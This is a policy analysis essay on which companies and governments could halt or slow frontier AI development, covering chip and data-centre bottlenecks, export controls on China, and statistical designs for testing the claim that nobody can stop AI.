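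The continued supply of open models depends on a few companies' decisions to publish weights, and those decisions can change. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly planning a closed release. Baidu switched from closed to open models after DeepSeek published R1. Alibaba, long a major publisher of weights, kept those of its large Qwen 4 model private. On 3 December 2026, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, compared with 93 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of new models, existing copies would remain in circulation, but open models would improve only as fast as the remaining publishers could improve them.

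## Bottlenecks: actors who might hold a veto

Nobody can recall published weights, but building the next frontier model still takes many advanced chips, which very few companies can make. This is the best evidence against the claim that no single actor can stop AI. In the earlier example of three labs and one supplier, the supplier had a veto because every training run needed its cooperation. Real chips keep working for years after they are sold, so a supplier that refuses to sell only prevents labs from getting new ones. A supplier's power depends on how soon a refusal would affect its customers and how long they would need to find a substitute.

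### From lithography machines to electricity

Makers of the most advanced chips print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that can do this. It has recently sold about 50 a year, for around $200 million or more each. The mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany and the light sources from an ASML subsidiary in California, so three governments could interrupt production. The Dutch government has never let ASML send an EUV machine to China. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

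If ASML stopped all sales, chip factories would keep using their existing machines, though these would gradually fail without ASML's engineers to service them. Progress at the frontier might not slow for a year or two, but nobody else could supply the machines for several years after that.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses ASML's EUV machines to make nearly all the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Samsung and Intel also own these machines, but a designer would have to rework its chips for their factories, and neither could quickly match TSMC's output. New factories take years to build. TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there at the end of 2024. If TSMC refused all orders for AI chips, deliveries would stop within months, and its competitors would probably need two or three years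 to replace much of the loss.

A refusal by TSMC would slow frontier AI development rather than halt it, since developers could keep training on the chips they had and keep improving their methods. They could also outbid other users for existing computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had computing power equal to fewer than 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of a world total of roughly 20 million. By outbidding every other user, the three could in principle have multiplied their computing power by five without any new chips. Worldwide capacity doubles about every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a fivefold increase equals about 16 months of growth. The three would gain less in practice because Google and Meta would also be bidding.

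AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. If one of them stopped, the other two could expand production, though not quickly. The two Korean companies acting together, or the South Korean government ordering both to stop, could cause a much longer shortage.

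Nvidia, the best-known company in the chain, is easier to replace than TSMC. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to around 5 million H100s, and that chips Google designed provide almost 4 million of that. Anthropic rents computing power mostly from Google and Amazon, and Amazon also designs chips. If Nvidia stopped selling chips, OpenAI, Meta and xAI would suffer most, and the lead would probably pass to Google or Anthropic.

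Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Unlike chip suppliers, the owners of data centres could stop training at once by switching off the machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. If Google and Amazon both cut off Anthropic, it would have to stop large training runs until it could rent enough computing power elsewhere. It probably would find some, because so much capacity serves other customers. One owner's refusal might therefore delay one developer by several months. If all five refused together, they could stop most frontier training in the United States. The main exception would be xAI, which owned most of its machines before SpaceX bought it.

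No one has a comparable position in electricity. AI chips now need about as much power as New York State does at its peak, but many utilities in many places supply it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly limit construction in the United States, while Gulf states offer energy and capital to attract developers. When a county turns down a data centre, the developer usually builds it in another county, and if a country turned down many, some would be built abroad. Refusing power therefore mostly moves frontier work elsewhere and delays it while the new site is built.

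### What Washington could order

The US government has more of this chain within its reach than any other actor. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Counting by owner gives a similar result. Cloud providers with headquarters in the United States hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, or 80 per cent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

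The government's clearest legal powers, however, concern other countries. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence for sending advanced chips abroad. It also claims authority over many goods that foreign companies make with American technology, and in December 2024 it added certain foreign-made chipmaking machines, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) explains. American officials can therefore forbid a Taiwanese company to supply certain Chinese customers.

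No statute plainly lets a president order an American company to stop training a model on American soil. The closest is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew every few years. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later withdrew, used the act to make developers report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. The act also allows a president to direct how companies allocate scarce materials and facilities for national defence. A president might try to use this power to assign chips to other work, and the companies would sue. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

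The US government as a whole could stop frontier training at home, because Congress could pass a law giving the president that authority. Without such a law, the president probably could not stop it for long. Under current law, the government can cut off a Chinese developer's supply of new chips far more easily than it can stop OpenAI from training frontier models.

### What Beijing and Brussels could order

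China's government can stop its own developers, and it already decides what hardware many of them use. In November 2025 it told state-funded data-centre projects to install only Chinese AI chips, and in December it required chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026). China cannot use either power to stop an American company, and if China alone halted development, the frontier would remain in the United States.

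China's main hold over other countries' AI is its supply of minerals. It is the largest producer of rare earths, which are used in the magnets and lasers of precision machinery. In October 2025 it greatly expanded its export controls on them, with extra scrutiny for buyers in the semiconductor industry, and demanded that foreign producers using Chinese materials comply too. Three weeks later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. Washington would tacitly hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

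Chinese officials had used one bottleneck to bargain over another, with some success until the United States imposed new chip rules in November 2026. China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Once stocks ran low, a full cut-off would delay new chipmaking equipment until other countries opened mines and refineries, but it would not shut down any data centre. Trump has said, without giving details, that the United States will have everything it needs in ten months, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*.

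China could also halt most of the world's production of advanced chips by blockading or attacking Taiwan, though this would severely damage China's own economy and might start a war with the United States.

The European Union's powers cover products more than research. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of models that took more than 10^25 operations to train normally have to test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to a model for evaluation, fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

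A developer that wants European customers therefore has a strong reason to adopt the safeguards, and may find it easier to adopt them everywhere. But it can keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, or use it only inside the company in California. The Commission can influence how developers build frontier models and can veto their sale in Europe. The power to delay frontier training belongs to a member state, the Netherlands, which decides whether ASML gets its export licences.

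### How much the chip controls have slowed China

The best available test of whether one state can slow another's AI development is the United States' restriction on sales of advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, tightened them in 2023 and extended them to high-bandwidth memory and more equipment in December 2024. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2024) gives the aim of the December changes as impairing China's ability to produce advanced semiconductors. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, so all the evidence about their effect is indirect.

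The effect on hardware is the easiest to see. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips. That was less than any one of the top American owners held, and the Chinese share had been falling.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates in two ways how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first method starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduces this figure to account for doubtful allegations, then scales it up by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The two methods give about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to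 1.6 million.

That would be about a third of all the computing power in China, but only 3 per cent of the world's. Customs records also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Including smuggled chips, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, compared with 16 million for the American cloud providers. (ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million for China, based on demand.) That eightfold gap is three doublings, or 21 months of growth at the worldwide rate. Distillation, good engineering and rented chips have helped Chinese developers keep their models only seven months behind American ones on average. Some of the hardware gap would exist without any controls, because American companies have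 spent far more.

### Renting what they could not buy

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent them abroad, apparently legally. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese provider. To this extent, the controls moved Chinese training abroad but did not prevent it. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese companies were renting. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could have been renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

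Under a rule BIS released on 16 November, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give Chinese-owned companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also applies to chips already abroad. An existing data centre with such customers has 90 days to obtain a licence if it wants to keep serving them, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Unless they are owned by American companies, most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, whatever the intended use.

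The rule may not survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and that BIS had asked Congress for a new law on the subject, which Congress has not passed. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already banned the practice, a claim the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open sarcasm.

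If the rule holds, the loss to China could be large but not crippling. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from overseas rental by the end of 2027, The Business Times reported. If all of that disappeared and nothing replaced it, China would have about two-thirds of the forecast computing power. That would set it back by about four months if its capacity doubles every seven months, or seven months if it doubles once a year. The falling Chinese share suggests that the slower rate is more accurate.

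In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for direct sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's best. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists the conditions, which include US testing and a cap on Chinese shipments at half of what Nvidia ships to customers in the United States. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

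By then about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. That is more than the roughly 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China during 2024 and 2025. The Chinese government evidently thought reducing its dependence on American technology was worth a considerable short-term loss of computing power.

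### What the controls did to Chinese developers

DeepSeek is the usual example of a Chinese company that thrived despite the controls. Its parent, the investment fund High-Flyer, had built up an unusually large stock of chips before the controls began. Only four other companies in China had as many, all of them major technology companies, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. DeepSeek's early success is therefore weak evidence of what a company could do without American chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban, not money.

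Chinese chips had not filled the gap by 2025. That year, Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* judged Huawei's output insufficient for frontier training because many developers had to share it and many of the chips were defective. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of the models it counted as wholly Chinese. When the November rule came out, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). Executives can have reasons to exaggerate such harm, such as winning subsidies, but investors seemed to agree with him. Shares in the developers MiniMax and Zhipu fell by more than 6 per cent at their lowest that day.

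The strongest evidence on the other side is the quality of Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the closed frontier on one measure. If the controls had slowed Chinese developers by several years, such a model should not exist yet. But The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed sales of these chips to China. If the study is right, the controls leak, and the models are weaker evidence of how Chinese developers would do under controls that worked.

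The controls have clearly reduced the computing power available to Chinese companies, and they have probably delayed some models. Nobody has measured that delay. Because the lag is small, controls as leaky as those before November 2026 are unlikely to have held Chinese developers back by more than several months, though tighter controls might do more.

Amodei calls stopping AI untenable, but he expects export controls to gain a few years. In his January essay he described chips and chipmaking tools as "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". He thinks China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity, and adds in a footnote that the export controls "appear to mostly just work".

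This fits badly with his claim that nobody could enforce a stop on authoritarian countries. A control that can delay a country for years is a form of enforcement, even if it cannot stop that country permanently. He would presumably reply that the control can only cause a delay, and that the democracies must use the time to finish first.

### Whether a veto would survive its use

ASML, TSMC and Nvidia must obey their governments, but each still has a veto of its own, because a government's power to forbid a sale does not remove the company's ability to refuse one. Selling the H200 in China required the consent of Washington, Nvidia and Beijing, and each has blocked it at some point. Licensing therefore tends to increase the number of actors who can block a sale.

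The objection is stronger when a government wants the supply to continue. American officials could use the Defense Production Act to make a company in the United States accept orders they considered necessary for national defence. Shareholders could also replace directors who turned away most of the company's revenue. A supplier acting alone against the wishes of Washington and its investors would probably not hold out for long, though its refusal would last much longer if a government had ordered it.

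Another objection is that when an actor uses a veto, others learn to do without what it controls. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China during 2025, at least nominally. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 per cent after the November rule because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips. China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips well before 2022, but the controls gave its companies a much stronger reason to buy from one another.

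China has still been slow to develop substitutes. After four years of controls, its largest gaps remain advanced chip production and high-bandwidth memory, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. A veto that lasts only until rivals build their own EUV machines would still cover most of the dates when Amodei and others expect powerful AI to arrive. The United States may also give up the controls before China makes them useless. Trump suggested in November that he might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

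Better methods also make restricting compute less effective, because they reduce the computation that a given capability requires, by roughly a factor of three each year on the earlier estimate. At that rate, a developer with an eighth of the computing power it wanted would make up the shortfall in ln 8/ln 3 years, or about 23 months, without obtaining another chip. This is a bigger problem for holding a country below a fixed level of capability than for keeping it behind a leader who is still advancing, since the leader can use better methods too.

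### Who could stop what, and for how long

The periods in this table are rough judgements based on the lags and building times above. They assume that the actor wants to refuse and that no government overrules it.

| Actor | What it could prevent | When others would feel it | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States, with a new law | Frontier training by every American developer | Within weeks | At least the seven months or so that China needs to catch up, and perhaps a few years with tight chip controls |
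| The United States, under existing law | Most large purchases and rentals of American-designed chips by Chinese companies | Within months | Several years, with leaks |
| ASML or the Dutch government | Expansion of advanced chip factories anywhere | After a year or two | Until about 2030 or later |
| TSMC or the Taiwanese government | Most growth in the world's supply of AI chips | Within months, though developers could buy up existing capacity | Two or three years |
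| The five largest data-centre owners together | Most frontier training in the United States | At once | Until developers secured other machines, perhaps a year or two |
| The European Commission | Sale of a particular model in the EU | Within months | As long as the law stands |

Only the United States could plausibly halt frontier AI development alone, and only until Chinese developers reached the level at which American ones had stopped. ASML and TSMC could slow development for longer but could not stop work on existing chips. Nvidia, a single South Korean memory maker or a single data-centre owner could seriously harm particular developers, but others would carry on. No AI developer belongs in the table. A developer that also owns data centres, such as Google, could stop its own training and cut off the customers who rent its computing power, but both its competitors and those customers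 could use other data centres.

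## Criteria for testing the claim

If TSMC ever refused all orders for AI chips, we would find out whether its competitors needed two or three years to replace much of the lost supply. "Nobody can stop AI" is harder to check because it doesn't specify who would stop what, for how long, or how anyone would measure the result. People who want a slowdown are often just as vague. The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?* quotes the AI sceptic Ed Zitron's complaint that "nobody has given a substantive explanation of what 'slowdown' means".

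### Six things to specify

To make a claim testable, the speaker has to specify the actor, the action, what the actor would have to give up to take it, the outcome, the size of effect that would count, the period, and the assumptions about what other actors will do. The table gives these details for one possible meaning of "nobody can stop AI".

| Part | In "nobody can stop AI" | In a testable version |
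|---|---|---|
| Actor | Nobody | Any one of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
| Action and cost | Stop | Trains no model more capable than its best existing one, and accepts the lost sales |
| Outcome | AI | The highest score of any released model on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Size of effect | Not stated | 5 points below the earlier trend, or four months of progress |
| Period | Not stated | One year from the day the company stops |
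| The others | Not stated | Respond as they like, under present laws and with present chip supplies |

The testable claim is that if any one of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI stopped training more capable models for a year, regardless of lost sales, the best released model at the end of that year would be less than 5 points below the earlier trend. The others could respond as they liked under present laws and with present chip supplies. A gap of 5 points or more would count against the claim. Someone who thinks a two-month delay is already serious can use a smaller number, but must choose it before the result is known.

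The cost matters because a company that can afford a six-week delay may not survive a year without a new product, so a short delay is weak evidence that the company could sustain a long one.

The result of a test can depend on which outcome it measures. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* separates two policies that people call a slowdown. Under one, companies accept limits on their computing power or on using AI to automate AI research. Under the other, they keep building but test each new model for longer before releasing it. Six extra months of testing would flatten an index of released models for six months, even if capability inside the companies grew as fast as before. A limit on training, however, might not slow the index for months, because companies could keep releasing models they had already trained.

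A single episode can refute a claim of control but cannot prove one, because control requires a plan that works however other actors respond, and an episode shows only one of their possible responses. If OpenAI stopped and the frontier carried on at full speed, that would prove that stopping did not give OpenAI control. If the frontier slowed instead, OpenAI would have shown influence but not control, because its rivals could have chosen to speed up.

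### "It will happen eventually"

People who doubt that AI will arrive "nearly as fast" without a leading company can still say that it will arrive eventually, meaning that someone will have built the system in question by some unspecified date. No observation within a stated period can contradict that claim, because if nobody has built the system by 2050, someone may still build it by 2051. The philosopher Karl Popper made the general point that a single example proves a statement that something exists somewhere, but no finite search can refute it.

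The claim that a breakthrough will happen "eventually" can also be true when one actor makes a great difference. In Model 1, where four developers depend on luck, the probability that none has succeeded after t years is e^(−Rt), where R is their combined success rate. This probability falls towards zero for any R above zero, so the breakthrough is certain to happen eventually with or without the leader, even though losing the leader doubles the average wait.

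Adding a time limit makes the claim testable. For example, "Someone else will reach this level within four months of when we would have" is false if nobody has reached it by then.

### Five tests

| Test | Question | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Does the frontier arrive later when an actor stops? | A year after one developer stops, the best model is at least 5 points below the earlier trend |
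| Substitution | Do rivals take up its customers, staff and computing power? | A year later, much of its staff and computing power has not moved to frontier work elsewhere |
| Bottleneck | Does withholding an input slow everyone? | One supplier refuses to sell, and every frontier developer falls behind the trend |
| Steering | Do others copy a safeguard without being forced? | Within a year, most rivals adopt a costly safeguard that no law or contract requires |
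| Prediction | Who forecasts the results of a stoppage better? | People who reject the claim make more accurate forecasts, recorded beforehand, than people who accept it |

The removal test directly measures the delay, which is the quantity in dispute. It is also the hardest test to carry out, because an important developer would have to stop for long enough to matter.

Substitution is easier to observe. Staff announce new jobs, cloud companies rent machines to new tenants, and customers' spending can be traced. It is harder to decide how much substitution is enough. In Model 1, rivals would have to absorb 92 per cent of the leader's rate of success to keep the delay under a month. If they absorbed half, the delay would be eight months. So even if a newspaper reported that "most" of a company's engineers had joined competitors, the delay could still be long. Customers are a poorer guide than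 engineers or chips, because a rival might spend the new income on something other than research. Customers might also not switch to the expected rivals. ChinaTalk doubts that the revenue American companies lost in a slowdown would all flow to Chinese ones.

The bottleneck test applies to the broader claim that no actor of any kind can slow AI. A supplier that slows only its own customers has shown only that it can choose who leads. A supplier's refusal to sell disproves the claim only if it also slows developers who have other suppliers. The expected effect may be modest. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the leading American developers have 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. By that rough measure,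 halving every developer's computing power would set the frontier back by about three months. A shortage that stopped computing power from growing would have a smaller effect at first, but the effect would increase each year.

To test for steering, people could examine Amodei's claim that rivals take an interest in a company's responsible practices when those practices draw recruits away from them. A rival can show interest without changing what it does, so the test should count adoption. It should also check whether the rival had already planned the practice and whether a government was about to require it.

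Anthropic's new 14-day rule is a suitable test case. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Amodei's November essay. The rule slows Anthropic's work significantly if AI does much of the research, and no law requires it. If most of Anthropic's rivals voluntarily adopted something similar by the end of 2027, that would be good evidence that one company can steer others.

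A fair test would also look for unwelcome imitation, because counting only copied safeguards would make Anthropic's influence look better than it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead the race on safety, and so encourages others to join both races. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice to help them get hired, which would mislead other companies about what recruits want.

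The prediction test can begin before anyone stops. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. It forecasts that limits on American companies' computing power or methods would take away a chunk of their lead but probably not all of it. Scoring this forecast would require a number and a date, such as "no Chinese model will take first place within a year of the limits". A common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave the event 90 per cent scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, and a lower average score is better.

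A conditional forecast doesn't necessarily measure the effect of the condition, though. Suppose forecasters expect much slower progress everywhere if OpenAI pauses for six months. They may be assuming that OpenAI would pause only after a disaster, which would bring new laws for every company. Their forecast could then be accurate even if the pause itself slowed nobody. Whoever writes the question has to state why OpenAI pauses, or ask for one forecast with the pause and one without it in otherwise identical circumstances.

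War games can help when no real stoppage is likely. Organisers give players the roles of companies and governments, announce an American pause or a chip embargo, and record what each player does. If they write down beforehand which moves would count against the claim, nobody can reinterpret the game afterwards. Players lose no real money or elections, so the game is weak evidence of what governments would choose. It is more useful for testing control, because if several capable teams all fail to find a way around an embargo, its designers have some reason to think it would hold against a determined opponent.

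### Comparing the frontier before and after

Researchers often study an event that affects everyone at once with an interrupted time series. They fit a trend to the measurements from before the event, extend it, and compare it with what happened later. In its simplest form:

Y = a + bt + cP + d(t − t₀)P

Here Y is the score of the best model at time t, and t₀ is the date of the event. P is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. The old trend is a + bt, c is a sudden jump at the event, and d is a change in the rate of progress. If the best score had been rising by 15 points a year and stopped completely, d would be −15 while the halt lasted. If progress resumed at the old rate after six months, the best score would stay 7.5 points below the old trend.

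This works only if the old trend would otherwise have continued, and for AI nobody can be sure which trend to extend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. Three measures showed clear acceleration, and separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted them best. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on any one measure, so the researchers could not determine a precise rate of growth. The fourth measure, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. So two people who agree on every score could still disagree about how capable the best models would have been without a pause.

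Acceleration can completely hide a pause. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If the whole frontier doubled its speed from 15 to 30 points a year, and every developer then stopped for six of the next 26 weeks, the frontier would gain about 11.5 points in the other 20 weeks. An analyst using the old trend would expect 7.5 points and find progress 4 points ahead, even though the pause had reduced the gain by about 3.5.

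Researchers can also easily see a change that is not there. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that describes the method behind Epoch's index, used simulated data to test how soon researchers would notice a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. With moderate noise, they noticed after two or three months. When the speed had not changed, the method gave a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. If a real change occurred in one period out of five and the method caught every one, only about 40 per cent of its alarms would be real. The paper recommends combining the method with other evidence. It simulated accelerations, so a halt might take more or less time to notice.

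### How long a halt would have to be

We can use the rate of 15 points a year to calculate how many points of progress a halt of the whole frontier would prevent, then compare that number with the uncertainty in the index.

| Length of halt | Points lost | Could the index show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.6 | No. Scores can move by roughly a point when Epoch re-estimates them |
| Six weeks | 1.7 | No. The score of a leading model is uncertain by about 3 points either way |
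| Three months | 3.75 | Barely |
| Six months | 7.5 | Probably |

The answer for three months comes from the range Epoch AI published in September for the next model to take the lead. The central forecast for 1 January 2027 was just under 170 points, with a 90 per cent chance of a score between 166.2 and 176.4. A model that would otherwise have matched the central forecast would have to lose almost 4 points to fall below the range. A model that would otherwise have scored at the top of the range could lose 10 points, or eight months of progress, and still be inside it.

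Something like this may already have happened. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, when Epoch's range ran from about 164 to 174. (The score and the range are not strictly comparable because Epoch changed its method.) The model could have scored 9 points less, the equivalent of seven months' progress, without falling below the range. A single model's score is therefore a poor test of even a long halt. Several models in a row scoring below the forecast would be more convincing, though errors in the underlying tests may affect all of them in the same way.

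A halt by one developer is harder to detect. If the follower keeps up its speed, the frontier loses only the gap between the two, as in Model 2. OpenAI was 0.8 points behind in mid-August 2026, so if Anthropic had closed for good, the loss on the index would have been too small to distinguish from noise. But if OpenAI had been relying on Anthropic's work and had slowed from 15 points a year to 10, the loss would have grown to 3.3 points after six months and 5.8 after a year. The testable version above uses a whole year and a threshold of 5 points because a shorter test could not distinguish a replaceable leader from one whose rivals depend on it.

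Amodei calls his company's six-week delay "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true commercially, because a company could lose first place in six weeks, but nobody will be able to detect the delay in the index with any confidence.

The index, for which Epoch AI combines 41 tests, also needs some that are still difficult for the best models. A test cannot show which of two models is better when both get nearly everything right, and many tests reach this point within months. Linking easy tests to hard ones helps, but if models got nearly everything right on the hard ones too, the index would level off whether or not anyone had paused. The tests are also weighted towards mathematics and programming, so the index might not show a pause that slowed progress in other kinds of work.

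### Comparing those who stopped with those who did not

If only one company stops, researchers could use the others for comparison. The usual method when an event affects a single company, region or country is synthetic control. Researchers take a group of similar units that the event did not affect, called the donor pool, and weight them so that their average closely tracks the affected unit before the event. The weighted average after the event is an estimate of what would have happened without it.

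Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller (2010) used the synthetic control method to assess a tobacco-control programme that California began in 1989. They built a "synthetic California", mostly from data on Utah, Nevada, Montana and Colorado, whose cigarette sales had followed California's before the programme began. By 2000, annual sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the synthetic version.

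For AI, one could build a synthetic Anthropic out of OpenAI and Google. But the method assumes that the event does not affect the companies used for comparison, and a pause by Anthropic might. Suppose Anthropic stops for four months, in which each of the three companies would otherwise have gained 5 points. If its rivals are unaffected, they gain 5 and the method correctly estimates Anthropic's loss as 5. If they hire its staff and gain 6, the estimate is 6. If they no longer have its new ideas to draw on and gain only 3, the estimate is 3. The last two estimates are wrong because the pause changed the rivals' speed. Whether a pause would do that is the main question in the dispute about replaceability, and the method assumes it would not.

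Statisticians have developed ways to relax this assumption, but none suits a field with so few companies. *A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference* (2024) allows some of the donor pool to be affected, as long as more than half of it is not. That condition might hold for 38 American states, but it is hard to believe of a handful of competing developers. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) can often handle a pool in which every unit is affected, but researchers must first specify how the effects spread, which in AI is much of what they would be trying to find out.

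The same paper warns that synthetic control can do worse than difference-in-differences, a simpler method that compares the affected unit's change with the average change in the others. Synthetic control gives the most weight to the units most like the affected one, which may also be the ones the event affects most. Anthropic's closest match is probably a company that sells similar models to similar customers and hires from the same pool of researchers, so it would also gain or lose most from Anthropic's absence.

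A small donor pool also makes it hard to rule out luck. Abadie and his coauthors treated each of the 38 other states in turn as if it had introduced California's programme, and found that none showed as large an effect relative to the error in its earlier fit. If the programme had done nothing, California would have come first out of 39 by chance about 2.6 per cent of the time. With Anthropic and four rivals, even the strongest possible result would occur by chance one time in five. *Identification and Bayesian Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2024) adds that a short record from before the event makes it easy to find weights that fit the past by accident. Some frontier developers have short records because they have released only a few leading models.

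If every developer stopped together, there would be nobody left to compare them with.

### Pauses that companies choose

The companies in these comparisons also choose when to pause, and they have good reason to do it when it will hurt them least. A company might pause while it waits for new chips, or just after releasing a model that will sell well for months. Several such pauses might cause no measurable delay, and an observer could wrongly conclude that a pause at a worse time would cause none either. The best evidence would come from a stoppage the company did not choose, such as one caused by a court order or a fire, just as Azoulay and colleagues used scientists' early deaths.

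Outsiders may not know when a pause began or how much of the company's work it covered. Anthropic told prospective investors in late October that it had recently decided to delay training a new model, but most people heard about it only at the end of November. According to Tech Trenches, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay. OpenAI's summer pause covered one kind of training, on models intended for deployment, and lasted two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Its largest planned training run was also on hold, but other work could continue. An analyst who marked OpenAI as "stopped" for those weeks would underestimate the effect of a full stop.

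An analyst who has the right dates could still look for the effect too early. A delay at the start of training shows up only when the company would have released the finished model, which may be half a year later or more. By then other companies will have released their own models, and perhaps paused as well. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could solve part of this problem by recording the planned date of each large training run before anyone decides to postpone it.

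### When nobody has tried

No government or company has ended frontier AI development. This is stronger evidence that none of them could have if an actor with the ability was likely to try.

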